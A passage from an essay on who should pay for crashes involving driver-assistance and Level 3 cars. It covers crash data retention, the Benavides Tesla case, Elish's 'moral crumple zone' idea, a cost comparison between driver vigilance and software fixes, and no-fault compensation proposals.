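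Manufacturers usually control these records. The 2024 Act lets the government require them to share information with insurers, but does not itself require it. The Department for Transport accepts the Law Commissions' recommendation on disclosure and is considering making disclosure mandatory. Manufacturers generally support sharing what insurers need to determine liability, but object to sharing more. Insurers also want the data for pricing, which raises harder privacy questions because the records show where people go and how they drive.

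The *Benavides* case shows what can go wrong when the defendant holds the evidence. According to News Anyway, Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it had never received the full crash data. In October 2024, specialists working for the victims extracted the data from the car's computer, which was in a police evidence facility. The data indicated that the car had detected the stop sign and the parked SUV but had neither braked nor given a collision warning. It flashed a message to take over immediately only when McGee no longer had time to react. A Tesla manager later testified that someone at the company had deleted Tesla's copy of the data, probably as part of a bulk deletion.

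Specialists recovered that data about 66 months after the crash. Britain is considering requiring companies to keep records for only 39 months, which allows three years for an injured person to sue and three more months to retrieve the data. This may be enough for the victim but not for the insurer, which can sue to recover its payment only after settling the victim's claim and then has two years to do so. If the van driver sued after 35 months and settled after 50, the insurer could sue as late as month 74, almost three years after the manufacturer was free to delete the records. The insurer should therefore ask for the data as soon as it learns of the crash.

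German law requires a Level 3 car to record the time and place whenever control passes between driver and system, the system issues a takeover request, or the system has a technical fault. These records are normally kept for six months, or for three years if the car has been in an accident. The keeper must arrange for a third party to receive the data if that party needs it for a claim arising from the accident.

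A manufacturer that sells its own motor insurance already has the data. Buchanan and Myers point out that, in theory, it would not need to recover what it pays on a claim, since it also made the allegedly defective product. That would save legal costs. But the company would also decide whether to record a crash as the customer's fault, which may raise the customer's premium, or as the fault of its own software. The customer would therefore want access to the log as much as a rival insurer does.

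### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish thinks that blame in such cases tends to fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, public accounts focused on the operators' errors, although the machines had given them confusing information.

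The Tempe crash partly fits this description because prosecutors charged the safety driver and not Uber, but an attentive driver could probably have stopped. Elish's idea fits the van example better, because that driver had four seconds, reacted at close to the average speed, and could still appear in the records as in control at impact.

Liability adds little to the incentives that drivers already have to supervise a Level 2 car. The usual argument for it is that somebody has to supervise the car, and people will do so less carefully if they do not have to answer for the result. This is plausible, but drivers already risk their own lives. The Tesla driver who died in Mountain View did not keep watching, even though he had complained about the fault that killed him. Most drivers also have insurance, so they do not pay claims themselves. They face a higher premium months later and, in rare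 cases, prosecution, whereas being locked out of the automation is an immediate penalty.

A more useful test is who can prevent the next claim at the lowest cost. Suppose a system would cause 1 claim per million miles on its own and drivers prevent half, leaving 0.5. To remove another 0.1, drivers could raise *s*, the share they prevent, from 50% to 60%, or the manufacturer could cut *f*, the system's own claim rate, by a fifth. A million miles at 30 mph takes about 33,000 hours, so if the extra concentration costs drivers the equivalent of even $1 an hour, the total is about $33,000. A $5 million software improvement, spread over a fleet that drives 2 billion miles, costs $2,500 per million miles. For a small manufacturer whose cars drive only 50 million miles, the same improvement costs $100,000 per million miles, so relying on drivers is cheaper.

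These figures are invented, but they suggest that large manufacturers should bear much of the cost of failures that recur across their fleets. Drivers should still bear the cost of lapses that are easy to avoid. A driver can easily leave a dropped phone on the floor, and no software engineer can do that for them. By this reasoning, dividing the blame in *Benavides* makes more sense than putting it all on either side, whether or not the $200 million was justified.

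The Chamber of Commerce warns that such verdicts act as an "innovation tax". Its argument has some force. If a feature prevents ten crashes and causes two, the manufacturer may pay for the two and receive nothing for the ten, so it might drop a feature that makes roads safer. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answers that liability encourages companies to build safer products (Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Much depends on whether the feature prevents more crashes than it causes. That is well established for automatic emergency braking, but HLDI's claims data do not show it for partial automation.

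At Level 3 the case for blaming the driver is weaker still. The law allows the driver to look away, so making them liable for a hazard that appears before the time budget runs out would penalise them for using the system as intended. The driver can easily stay awake, remain in the seat and respond to the request. Britain's rules, once in force, would make the criminal penalty apply roughly to failures to do these things.

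An insurer uses recovery to pass the cost of bad software back to the company that can fix it, and Travelers counts the resulting incentive to build safer vehicles as a key benefit of the present system. The incentive is much weaker if recovery is too expensive to attempt. Ten thousand bumper claims at £3,000 each come to £30 million, yet no single claim would justify a lawsuit. An insurer and a manufacturer could instead agree in advance that the manufacturer will refund a fixed share of every claim in which the system was on within five seconds of impact. This rule would misclassify some crashes, but over thousands of small claims the errors might matter less than the legal fees saved.

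Some scholars would make compensation independent of who was in control. Buchanan and Myers describe a proposal by the law professor Kyle Logue under which manufacturers would compensate the victims of every crash involving their vehicles, whatever the cause or level of automation. Nobody would need a log to decide who pays the victim. But manufacturers would also pay for crashes caused by drunk drivers in cars with no automation, and would have to recover that cost through the price of the car. In a RAND survey that Buchanan and Myers cite, none of the industry experts thought a national no-fault system was likely to succeed.
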